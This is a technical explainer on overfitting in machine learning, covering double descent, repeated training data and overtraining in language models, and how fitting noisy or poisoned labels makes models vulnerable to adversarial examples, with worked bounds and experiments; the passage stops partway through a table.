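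But early stopping also leaves out any real pattern in a weak direction, so how long to train depends on the quality of the data. In Advani and Saxe's model, the best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

### When test error falls again

Test error can fall again after it first rises. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) reports a five-layer image network whose test error on CIFAR-10, with 20% random label noise, fell, rose and fell again as training continued. This is double descent over epochs. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed it to longer training raising the effective complexity of the model. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* instead proposes that parts of the model that learn at different speeds can each have their own U-shaped error curve, and that two such curves with minima at different times can add up to a double descent. This explanation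 doesn't require a model with more parameters than examples.

Suppose a linear model is trained on 100 examples with noise variance σ² = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, and new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. Two input directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.001, each contain a real pattern that adds 1 to the squared error until the model learns it. Another fifty directions, each with variance 0.1, contain no pattern, and fitting the noise in each adds at most 0.01 to the error.

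| Steps | 0 | 20 | 500 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above the noise level | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 0.52 |

The model learns the strong pattern, then the noise, and finally the slow pattern. Someone who stopped training when the error first rose would end up with twice the error of someone who kept going.

In real networks, whether further training helps depends on the amount of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the width of image networks and the share of random labels. Without added noise, test error fell throughout training. In wide networks with intermediate noise (2.5% to 5% or 7.5%, depending on the width), test error showed double descent and was lowest at the end. With 10% noise, the first minimum was lower, so stopping early gave better results. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also found that double descent disappeared when the label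 noise was removed. A practical precaution is to train well past the first minimum once, if compute allows, before relying on early stopping for similar runs.

Grokking is a more extreme delay, in which a network reaches almost zero training error but its test error stays high until after much more training. Researchers have mostly studied it in small networks on algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. Before the test error falls, the network is overfitted in the sense of having a large generalisation gap. But the training answers in such tasks can be free of noise, and more training closes the gap.

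Grokking is harder to define for large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most of these models see their pre-training text only about once, and that developers judge them on tasks quite different from predicting that text. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of training text from those whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the models succeeded on the unseen phrases later than on the seen ones. This delay resembles grokking, but in grokking the network has already fitted all its training data before it generalizes.

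### Repeating text in language-model training

Advani and Saxe point out that overtraining in the classical sense can't happen when a model uses each example only once, because every new example gives an unbiased estimate of how to reduce the true error. This protected language models for a long time, but developers are now running short of new text and increasingly repeat what they have.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) from CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages. The loss on held-out text was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. After 32 epochs, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters were worse than after one epoch. This is overfitting in the sense that test error rises with training time.

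A second epoch did almost as much good as fresh text. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by approximately

0.02 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U,

for N parameters, U unique tokens and R epochs. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text. For example, four epochs over a billion tokens with 200 million parameters give z = 0.6 and a cost of about 0.012. Doubling the model roughly doubles the cost unless the unique text doubles too. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on CommonCrawl stayed near four.

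These figures come from small models that Chai and Xiong trained without dropout or weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), so better-regularised models may tolerate more repetition. The type of text matters too. In a small model, 16 epochs on computer code clearly raised the held-out loss above its minimum, while 16 epochs on books did not.

One of their experiments shows that the generalisation gap can be a misleading measure of harm. Repeating each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset once per epoch, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte but nearly closed the gap between seen and unseen text. The model probably forgot earlier portions while it trained on later ones, so it did badly on seen text as well as unseen text.

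Repeating only part of the data can also harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied only how many times each document appeared. Held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats are nearly as useful as new text. With very many repeats, the 10% contains so few distinct documents that a model can perhaps memorise them without losing much else.

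Changing the training method delays overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Diffusion language models learn to restore hidden parts of a text instead of always predicting the next token, and repeated training data harms them less. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) still found that their validation loss eventually rises, sooner for larger models and later with more unique text. Their benchmark performance usually started to decline long after the loss started to rise.

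### Fine-tuning for many epochs

The mismatch between loss and performance is greater in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on long worked solutions to problems. It fixed the number of updates at 51,200, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

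| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

By 32 epochs, all three models predicted every token of the training solutions correctly. Judged by its loss on held-out solutions, Olmo3-7B had overfitted in every sense. That loss rose substantially and was much higher than the training loss, and the model had memorised unpredictable details of wording, which are effectively noise. However, its answers improved over the same period, so it showed no overfitting by that measure.

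Part of the explanation is that Olmo3-7B finished more of its solutions after longer training. It finished only 24% before reaching the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished solution can't be correct. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that fine-tuning may also bring out abilities the model already had, in which case matching the held-out wording would matter little.

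The Qwen models got worse when trained for too many epochs, the smaller one severely. But because the budget was fixed, the models trained for 128 epochs saw only 400 different examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm came from repetition and how much from having less data.

### Pre-training for too long

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pre-training can do harm even without repeated data. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, saved at different points in its pre-training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

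They did not see this harm in the larger OLMo-7B, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough. The comparison was also confounded because pre-training gradually lowers the learning rate, so versions saved at different points of one run differ in their final learning rate as well as their number of training tokens.

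Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training small models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each number of tokens, each time lowering the learning rate to zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. At first the gains from training outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond some point, further pre-training made the models perform worse after the noise was added. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. When they chose the best rate for each model, the harm remained on some tasks and disappeared on others.

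If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small distance d, the loss on the original data rises by about ½κd², where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. A model in a sharp valley (high κ) is therefore more sensitive than one in a flat valley, because the same change in weights raises its loss more. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that lowering the learning rate during pre-training takes the model into sharper valleys. They also found that models fine-tuned with smaller steps retained more of their general abilities, even when all had reached the same fine-tuning loss.

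Changing the pre-training recipe reduces the harm, as expected if sharpness is the cause. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom reported the original effect, tried a method designed to find flat valleys. In a model with 60 million parameters, this method reduced the rise in the original loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1. Higher learning rates and a shorter final period of lowering them also helped, even where they made the base model slightly worse. In a model with 1 billion parameters, using the flat-valley method only late in training reduced the loss of general abilities from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. The harm from long pre-training therefore seems to be more a result of common recipes than an unavoidable result of using more data, although nobody has tested this on the largest models.

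In catastrophic overtraining, the base model predicts new text better the longer it trains, and the error rises only after someone changes the weights. This isn't overfitting in any of the usual senses, because it doesn't depend on a widening gap between training and test error or on fitting noise exactly.

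## Why does fitting wrong labels create adversarial examples?

"Overfitting" here means interpolating noisy data, which is fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. The model then gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled training point, and usually at inputs very close to it. An attacker can therefore fool the model by moving a nearby input towards such a point. New inputs seldom land that close by chance, so test error can stay low.

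Suppose a model fits every training label, and the inputs fall into regions so small that an attacker can move any input to any other point in its region without exceeding the perturbation limit. A single wrong label then makes every input in its region vulnerable. If 1% of the training labels are wrong at random and a region holds 300 training points, the probability that at least one of its labels is wrong is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 100 training points the probability is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%. More data usually makes a model more accurate, but if the model fits every label, more data also makes more inputs vulnerable.

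*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) contains an early version of this argument, for classifiers that fit noisy training data exactly while their test error approaches the best possible. Such a classifier is wrong in a small "basin of attraction" around each wrongly labelled training point. As the training set grows, the total probability of these basins shrinks to zero. But if every input has some chance of a wrong label, there is eventually a basin within any chosen distance of every input. The classifier can then be almost perfect on random inputs and still have an adversarial example close to each of them. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes.

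### A guarantee for clustered data

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version that gives a sample size. They assume that much of the data lies in K balls of radius ρ, measured in whichever norm limits the attacker. The balls must meet three conditions:

- Together they hold at least a share c₁ of the data.
- Each holds at least c₂/K of the data, where c₂ is no larger than c₁.
- All the inputs in any one ball have the same true class.

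Random noise flips each training label with probability η. Suppose the number of training examples, m, satisfies

m ≥ (K/(ηc₂)) · log(K/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

The proof extends the calculation with 300 points. A given training example lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that none of the m examples does this is at most (1 − ηc₂/K)^m, which is at most δ/K for the required m. These chances sum to at most δ over the K balls, so the chance that at least one ball lacks a wrong label is at most δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so if every ball contains a wrongly labelled training point, the attacker can move any input in a ball onto one. The classifier has fitted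 the wrong label there, so it answers wrongly.

For example, suppose the data is split equally among ten separate balls, so c₁ and c₂ are both 1. If 5% of the labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the theorem requires 200 · log(200), or about 1,060 examples. Each ball then contains about 106 training examples, about five of them with wrong labels. With 95% probability, any classifier that fits this training set has an adversarial error of 100%, however low its test error. The theorem defines adversarial error using true labels, so none of this error comes from noise in the test labels.

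The assumptions are strong. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, object that nobody has shown that real image datasets consist of dense balls with one class in each. They found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes were not much further apart than images of the same class, which makes such balls unlikely.

### A guarantee for any bounded data

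Paleka and Sanyal's own theorem does without both assumptions. It requires only that the data lie in a bounded region. Let ρ now be the attacker's whole budget, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover the region. If

m ≥ (8N/η) · log(2N/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/4.

Without the assumptions, some balls may hold so little data that no wrong label ever lands in them, and a ball may contain inputs from both classes. The proof gets around this by working with one class and ignoring the nearly empty balls. For two classes it runs as follows:

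1. Take a class that makes up at least half of the data. With high probability, at least m/4 of the training examples belong to it.
2. Cover this class with N balls, and drop every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. The dropped balls together hold less than half of the class, so the remaining balls hold at least half.
3. A training example from this class lands in a given remaining ball and has a wrong label with probability at least η/(2N). The chance that none of the m/4 examples does so is at most exp(−ηm/(8N)), which is at most δ/(2N) for the required m. With high probability, therefore, every remaining ball contains a wrongly labelled example.
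4. Every input of this class in a remaining ball is within ρ of a wrongly labelled example, so the attacker can fool the classifier on it. These inputs make up at least half of a class that makes up at least half of the data, which gives the quarter.

For N = 10 and η = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 1,600 · log(400), or about 9,600 examples. At least about 2,400 of them belong to the class in the proof, and each remaining ball receives on average at least six wrong labels. In the example with ten tidy balls, 1,060 examples guaranteed an adversarial error of 100%. Without the assumptions, the theorem therefore requires about nine times as much data and guarantees a quarter of the adversarial error.

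The theorem also applies to part of the data. For a region that holds a share r of the inputs, the guaranteed adversarial error is r/4, and the required number of examples is (8N/(rη)) · log(2N/δ), where N counts only the balls that cover that region. Suppose 20% of the inputs are so alike that one ball covers them all. With 5% label noise and δ = 0.05, about 3,000 examples then guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%, no matter how many balls it takes to cover the rest of the data.

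### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small task they call toy-MNIST. They made each of 4,000 training examples by copying one of two MNIST images, a single 0 and a single 1, and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to its pixels. They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They attacked the trained network with 400 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the full brightness range.

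When σ² was small, the copies of each digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't distinguish the wrongly labelled ones well enough to memorise them. Its training error stayed high, but its test error and adversarial error were low. With a larger σ², the random pixel noise made individual images distinguishable, and the network fitted every label. Its test error then rose with the share of wrong labels, and its adversarial error rose even more. At σ² = 1, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

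When σ² was small, the training set contained wrong labels but the network was still hard to fool. This suggests that the harm comes from fitting wrong labels, not from their mere presence. This control is imperfect, since changing σ² also changes the inputs the network has to classify.

They found the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset. They gave random labels to a varying share of the training images, trained a network with four convolutional layers for 60 epochs, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels increased, while test error rose much more slowly. The results hardly varied between runs.

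To see whether wrong labels make a network fragile everywhere or only near the mislabelled points, Sanyal and colleagues projected the activations of the toy-MNIST network's last hidden layer onto two dimensions. Most of the 0s that the attack caused the network to misclassify as 1s lay close to training images of a 0 labelled "1", and the same held for 1s misclassified as 0s. This is what the theorem predicts, although the task was very simple.

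The number of adversarial examples also grew with training. By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images but not the wrongly labelled ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the labels. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is why early stopping can make a network harder to attack. In regression experiments, Peng and Yang likewise found that the error under attack was usually lowest much earlier in training than the ordinary error.

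### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

In adversarial training, the model has to give a training point's label to every input within the allowed perturbation of that point. Fitting a wrong label is therefore harder, because the model has to give wrong answers throughout a region instead of at a single point. If memorised wrong labels cause vulnerability, a network that resists attacks should have left some of them unfitted.

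Sanyal and colleagues checked this by assigning random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinarily trained network reached 100% accuracy on this training set. A network trained adversarially with a perturbation budget of 0.3 misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

When the adversarially trained network in this experiment failed to fit an example, the cause was almost always a random label. That is weaker than Sanyal and colleagues' conclusion that robust training avoids fitting label noise. If they used the standard MNIST training set of 60,000 images, about 9,000 images would have received random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 8,100 would have been wrong, and the network would still have fitted nearly nine in ten of those.

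MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain wrong labels that nobody added deliberately. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both datasets among the training images that robustly trained networks got wrong. An ordinarily trained network had fitted all the mislabelled images they identified.

Robust training also fails to fit some unusual images whose labels are correct, such as a rare kind of cat, because a rare example looks much like a mislabelled one. This lowers ordinary accuracy when the test set contains similar rare images. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 image network scored 99.98% on clean training images and 95.25% on clean test images, compared with 86.03% and 81.62% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Sanyal and colleagues also measured self-influence, which is roughly how much training on an example raises a model's chance of getting that example right.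 The images that only the robust network got wrong tended to have high self-influence, so the ordinarily trained network had probably memorised them.

Other work shows that adversarially trained networks can memorise a great deal. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) picked out the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that models most often got wrong during training. An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% accuracy on these images under attack if it had trained on them and 0% if it had not, so it must have memorised them instead of learning a pattern that they share with other images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cites evidence that networks can fit adversarial examples with completely random labels, although whether training converges depends on the algorithm.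 How much noise a robustly trained network ignores therefore depends on the training method and dataset.

### Why the theorems can't explain MNIST

The effect was strong in experiments with ordinary amounts of data, but Paleka and Sanyal's theorem guarantees an effect only when the training set is large compared with N, which is enormous for images.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal give a deliberately rough estimate that covering all possible images of this size would take about 10^784 balls, so the theorem would need at least that many training examples. A ball of radius 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm is a cube with sides of 0.2, so five cubes along each pixel's dimension are enough, for a total of 5^784, or about 10^548. Both numbers are vastly larger than the 50,000 or so images in the experiment.

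Real digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so the true N must be smaller. If the data vary in only k directions, N grows roughly like (1/ρ)^k. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether this smaller N would let the theorem explain the results of Sanyal and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and also with 10% label noise at a budget of 0.004. Ignoring logarithms, the theorem requires the noise rate times the number of examples to grow in proportion to N. Multiplying the budget by 4 should then divide the necessary noise rate by 4^k. The noise rate fell by a factor of 7, which gives k ≈ 1.4. CIFAR-10 images vary in more directions than that, so the theorem doesn't describe what happens in these networks.

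A better proof can't remove the problem, because a classifier can sometimes fit many wrong labels and remain robust. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. An input's true class depends on whether its first coordinate is above 1/2, and the attacker can move an input a Euclidean distance of less than 1/4. Their classifier gives each training point its training label, even if that label is wrong, and gives every other input its true class.

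In high dimensions this classifier is very hard to attack. Two random points on the sphere are almost always at nearly a right angle, so they are about 1.4 apart, far more than the budget. An attacker who starts from a random input therefore almost never has a training point within reach. Paleka and Sanyal prove that the classifier's adversarial error tends to zero as d grows, even with 1.01^d training examples, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10.

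The construction is artificial in two ways. Almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere has a first coordinate close to zero, so nearly all the inputs belong to one class, and no normal training procedure would produce a function that is wrong only at isolated points. But it does show that no theorem covering all classifiers and all data can guarantee vulnerability from a realistic number of wrong labels in high dimensions. To explain the experiments, a theory has to take into account how networks fit wrong labels.

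### How networks enlarge the effect

Many functions fit the same training data, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of them over others. Paleka and Sanyal argue that the bias of neural networks spreads the effect of a wrong label much further than fitting it requires.

They illustrate this with inputs that lie along a horizontal line in a plane. Because the data never vary vertically, they don't show how the model should behave above the line. A model can fit a wrong label by giving the wrong answer only at that point, or with a T-shaped region of wrong answers, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the line. New inputs always fall on the line, so both models have essentially the same test error. But an attacker can make the second model give a wrong answer by pushing an input upwards into the head of the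 T.

Suppose the line is 100 units long, ten points on it have wrong labels, and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. If the model is wrong only at those points, they expose the inputs within 0.1 on either side, or 2% of the line. If the head of each T lies within 0.1 of the line and extends 2 units to either side, the ten wrong labels can expose 40%. Wider heads would expose more of the line with the same number of wrong labels and the same budget.

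Paleka and Sanyal then looked for this shape in real networks. They generated 50 points in three dimensions, with the class depending only on the first coordinate and almost no variation in the third. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted them all. On the plane where the third coordinate is zero, only small areas lay within 0.04 of a mislabelled point. But moving inputs on this plane by 0.04 along the third coordinate put nearly all of them into one class, and moving them the opposite way put them into the other. An attacker able to move inputs by 0.04 could therefore change almost any prediction. They repeated this with three random seeds. The experiment is tiny, but it shows how five wrong labels could make almost every input vulnerable.

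This would explain why the effect appears with far less data than the general theorem requires. Their paper contains no proof for networks, but they conjecture that the number of examples needed for a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of inputs and hidden units. Networks may also tend to learn class boundaries that are too simple to be robust, which would cause vulnerability even without wrong labels.

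### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

The theorems and the MNIST experiments assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. People are more likely to mislabel some images than others, and this makes a large difference.

Paleka and Sanyal compared human labelling mistakes with uniformly random noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the human mistakes, they took the majority vote of three annotators as each image's label, which left about 9% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit these labels exactly. For comparison, they trained others on the original labels and on labels with the same amount of uniform noise. Under ℓ∞ PGD attacks, uniform noise produced a higher adversarial error than human mistakes on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained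 on the original labels.

Their explanation is that human mistakes tend to involve unusual images, which have few others near them. Suppose half of all inputs fall into 10 common groups of equal size, and the other half fall into 10,000 rare groups of equal size. An attacker can move an input anywhere within its group but not out of it. One wrong label in a common group exposes 5% of all inputs, but one in a rare group exposes only 0.005%, so a hundred of those expose at most 0.5%. Paleka and Sanyal prove more generally that if noise affects only the rare groups, some classifier fits all the noisy labels with very little adversarial error, whereas uniform noise at the same overall rate makes every interpolating classifier vulnerable.

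They also checked whether the mislabelled images were unusual. The CIFAR-10 images that annotators mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, which means that models were worse at predicting their labels without having trained on them. This fits the explanation, although it doesn't rule out other differences between human and random mistakes.

Lee and colleagues found something similar in adversarial training when they assigned random labels to either the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models or the 5,000 that were easiest. Random labels on the easiest images steadily reduced accuracy under attack as training went on, while random labels on the hardest images reduced accuracy on clean images but barely affected accuracy under attack. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a model will be.

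### When an attacker chooses the wrong labels

In label poisoning, an attacker who knows the data could place each wrong label where it exposes the most inputs to adversarial attack. Paleka and Sanyal proved a limit on how much more dangerous this can be than random label noise.

Suppose an attacker adds ηm wrongly labelled examples to a training set of total size m, at points of their own choice, and this makes a share R of all inputs vulnerable at budget ρ. Random noise at the same rate η then makes at least R/2 of the inputs vulnerable at budget 2ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the training set has at least

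(2m/R) · log(ηm/δ)

examples. The result counts only vulnerability due to wrong labels, and leaves out inputs that are vulnerable because they lie near a boundary between classes.

The proof again leaves out regions with too little data. The attacker's wrong labels expose a set of balls, and some of these balls hold enough data for random noise to hit them eventually. The logarithm accounts for the extra examples needed to hit the last few balls. The budget has to double because a random wrong label may land near the edge of a ball instead of at its centre.

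The increase in data can be substantial, although Paleka and Sanyal describe it as slight. If m = 2,000, η = 0.05 and R = 0.5, the attacker uses 100 wrong labels. With random noise and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 61,000 examples, of which about 3,000 have wrong labels, and it guarantees that a quarter of the inputs are vulnerable. Careful placement could therefore still greatly reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip. The result is more worrying for developers who collect large amounts of carelessly labelled data, since enough of it can cause much of the same damage without an attacker.

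Poisoning can also be hard to notice. In the toy-MNIST experiment, some noise rates raised adversarial error while test error stayed near zero. Sanyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert wrong labels to make a model easy to fool without reducing its ordinary test accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that victims may detect flipped labels through abnormal test errors, but a check for this kind of poisoning has to measure adversarial error too.

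Carefully chosen wrong labels can also reduce ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that RoBERTa, a language model, became substantially less accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews after fine-tuning on poisoned labels, and that the drop in accuracy grew with the attacker's budget. Standard adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs rather than altered labels, didn't protect adequately against this. The paper proposes FLORAL, a method that trains the model against an attacker who flips labels.

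Correcting the labels removes this source of vulnerability, whether the mistakes were deliberate or not, but Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and identifies label noise as one of several causes of vulnerability. Models are also easier to attack when they have too few training examples, their inputs have many dimensions, or the classes lie close together.

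## Is every model that fits noisy data exactly easy to attack?

Some models fit every noisy label and still resist small attacks, but the proofs only hold for inputs with very many dimensions. In regression with only a few input features, overfitting, meaning fitting the noisy data exactly, makes any model easier to attack.

### Errors that a test set misses

A linear model predicts a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has learned a weight w along a direction where the true weight is zero, and that inputs vary along this direction with variance λ. This mistake adds λw² to the ordinary squared error. An attacker who moves an input a distance r along this direction shifts the prediction by rw, however small λ is.

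With λ = 0.0001, w = 10 and r = 0.1, the mistake adds only 0.01 to the ordinary error. The attack shifts the prediction by 1, so the squared shift is 1, a hundred times the ordinary increase. Inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 along this direction, so the attacker moves the input ten standard deviations, and a random test set won't contain an input that far out.

When a linear model has many weights, the attacker's best move is parallel to the weight vector w. A move of length r then shifts the prediction by r times the vector's length, ‖w‖. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that the adversarial risk, or average worst-case squared error, is always at least r²‖w‖² plus the ordinary risk and at most twice that sum. If a linear model has a low ordinary risk, the length of its weight vector is therefore enough to tell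 whether it is easy to attack.

### Benign overfitting makes the weights long

The earlier case of benign overfitting had 100 training examples with noise of variance 1 and 10,000 weak input directions, each with variance 0.001. Fitting the noise in those directions added only 0.01 to the ordinary squared error.

The same weights do much more harm under attack. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10, so fitting an error of 1 in its label takes a weight vector with a squared length of 1/10. The weak parts of the 100 inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up to about 10. An attack with r = 0.1 then causes a squared shift of 0.1, ten times the squared error that the noise adds without an attack.

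More data increases the contrast. In the table, the total variance of the weak directions stays at 10, but their number grows as the square of the number of examples, n.

| Training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak directions | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Ordinary error from noise in the weak directions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Squared shift from an attack with r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

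Hao and Zhang prove that a minimum-norm linear model is easy to attack whenever it overfits benignly and the noise isn't too small. If n is the number of training examples, S the total variance of the weak directions and σ² the noise variance, the squared length of the weights is at least a constant times nσ²/S. Benign overfitting requires S to be small compared with n, which makes this bound large. As n grows, the ordinary risk therefore tends to zero while the adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed attack budget, even if the true function is robust.

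The harm in fitting noisy data exactly comes from fitting the noise. If the targets contain no noise, the minimum-norm model's weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so their norm is at most that of the true weights. Hao and Zhang's result accordingly requires σ² to be much larger than S/n.

### Would a penalty on large weights help?

Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it seems an obvious remedy, and it works in the example with 100 training points. Suppose the true weights lie in the strong directions and have a total squared length of 1. A penalty of k = 0.1 then cuts the squared length of the noise-fitting weights from about 10 to 2.5. The model no longer fits the training data exactly, but its total ordinary error stays near 0.10.

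The penalty works so well here because a wide gap separates the strong directions, which carry the signal, from the weak ones. Hao and Zhang study the case where the input variances and the true weights both fall off gradually and the noise is neither too small nor too large. They prove that, for every penalty, either the adversarial risk or the ratio of the ordinary risk to that of the unpenalised model grows without limit as n grows.

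The theorem concerns how fast the ordinary risk falls. A ridge model's ordinary risk could still tend to zero, but more slowly than without the penalty. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the two risks can't both be small.

Hao and Zhang also describe when the trade-off disappears. If the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model can use only the most important directions and be accurate and robust. If the true weights are very small, a larger penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. They say that nobody knows in practice where to cut off the unimportant directions, but a developer could choose the penalty by measuring error under attack on held-out data.

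They extend the first result to very wide networks with one hidden layer, in a regime where training changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow faster than the square of the number of inputs. Their example has n² inputs and eⁿ hidden units for n training examples, so 100 training examples would mean 10,000 inputs and about 10^43 hidden units. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, cite an earlier proof that this regime itself conflicts with robustness. The result may therefore have little bearing on networks whose weights change substantially in training.

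### A limit for every interpolating model

The minimum-norm model is only one of many that fit the data. For regression with a fixed number of features, Peng and Yang rule out the possibility that another resists attacks better. They study the lowest adversarial risk any interpolating model can achieve when the true function is the hardest one in a class of smooth functions.

They assume that the d input features lie between 0 and 1 and that every part of this cube contains a fair share of the inputs. They call a model δ-interpolating if it misses each training value by at most δ, so δ = 0 is an exact fit. If the true function has a bounded slope, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is, up to constant factors,

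r² + n^(−2/(2+d)) + the average over x of E[max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²],

where ξᵢ is the noise in the i-th training value, the maximum is over the training points within r of x, and ₊ replaces negative numbers with zero.

The r² term arises because the true function can change by an amount proportional to r within the attack budget, so even a perfect model makes errors under attack. The next term is the error from having only n training examples. Both terms also apply to models that don't have to interpolate, so the last term is the error that interpolation adds.

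To prove this, suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so that every training value is pure noise. A δ-interpolating model must then predict a value within δ of the noise ξᵢ at the i-th training point. The attacker moves the input to the training point within reach that has the largest |ξᵢ|, where the model's error is at least |ξᵢ| − δ.

No interpolating model can avoid this. A crude one achieves the lowest possible risk by taking a good smooth estimate of the function and changing it only at the training points, to match the observed values. Replacing these isolated jumps with narrow, smooth spikes gives the same rate if the spikes narrow fast enough as n grows, so smoothness alone doesn't protect an interpolating model.

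### Why more data can hurt

More training data puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach, as it does with wrong labels in classification. The table shows this for a model with one input feature that fits every training value exactly. The noise has variance 1, and the attacker can move an input by r = 0.0005 in either direction.

| Training points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
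| Average number within reach of an input | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extra squared error from interpolation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

When the training set is small, the attacker often has no training point within reach. With 10,000 points, there are usually several, and the attacker can pick the noisiest. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". The ordinary error of a well-chosen interpolating model still keeps falling as the training set grows.

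How much this matters depends on how closely the model fits the noise. Peng and Yang distinguish three regimes.

| Degree of interpolation | Largest allowed miss δ | Effect on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At least a constant times √(log n) | The risk still falls at the best possible rate |
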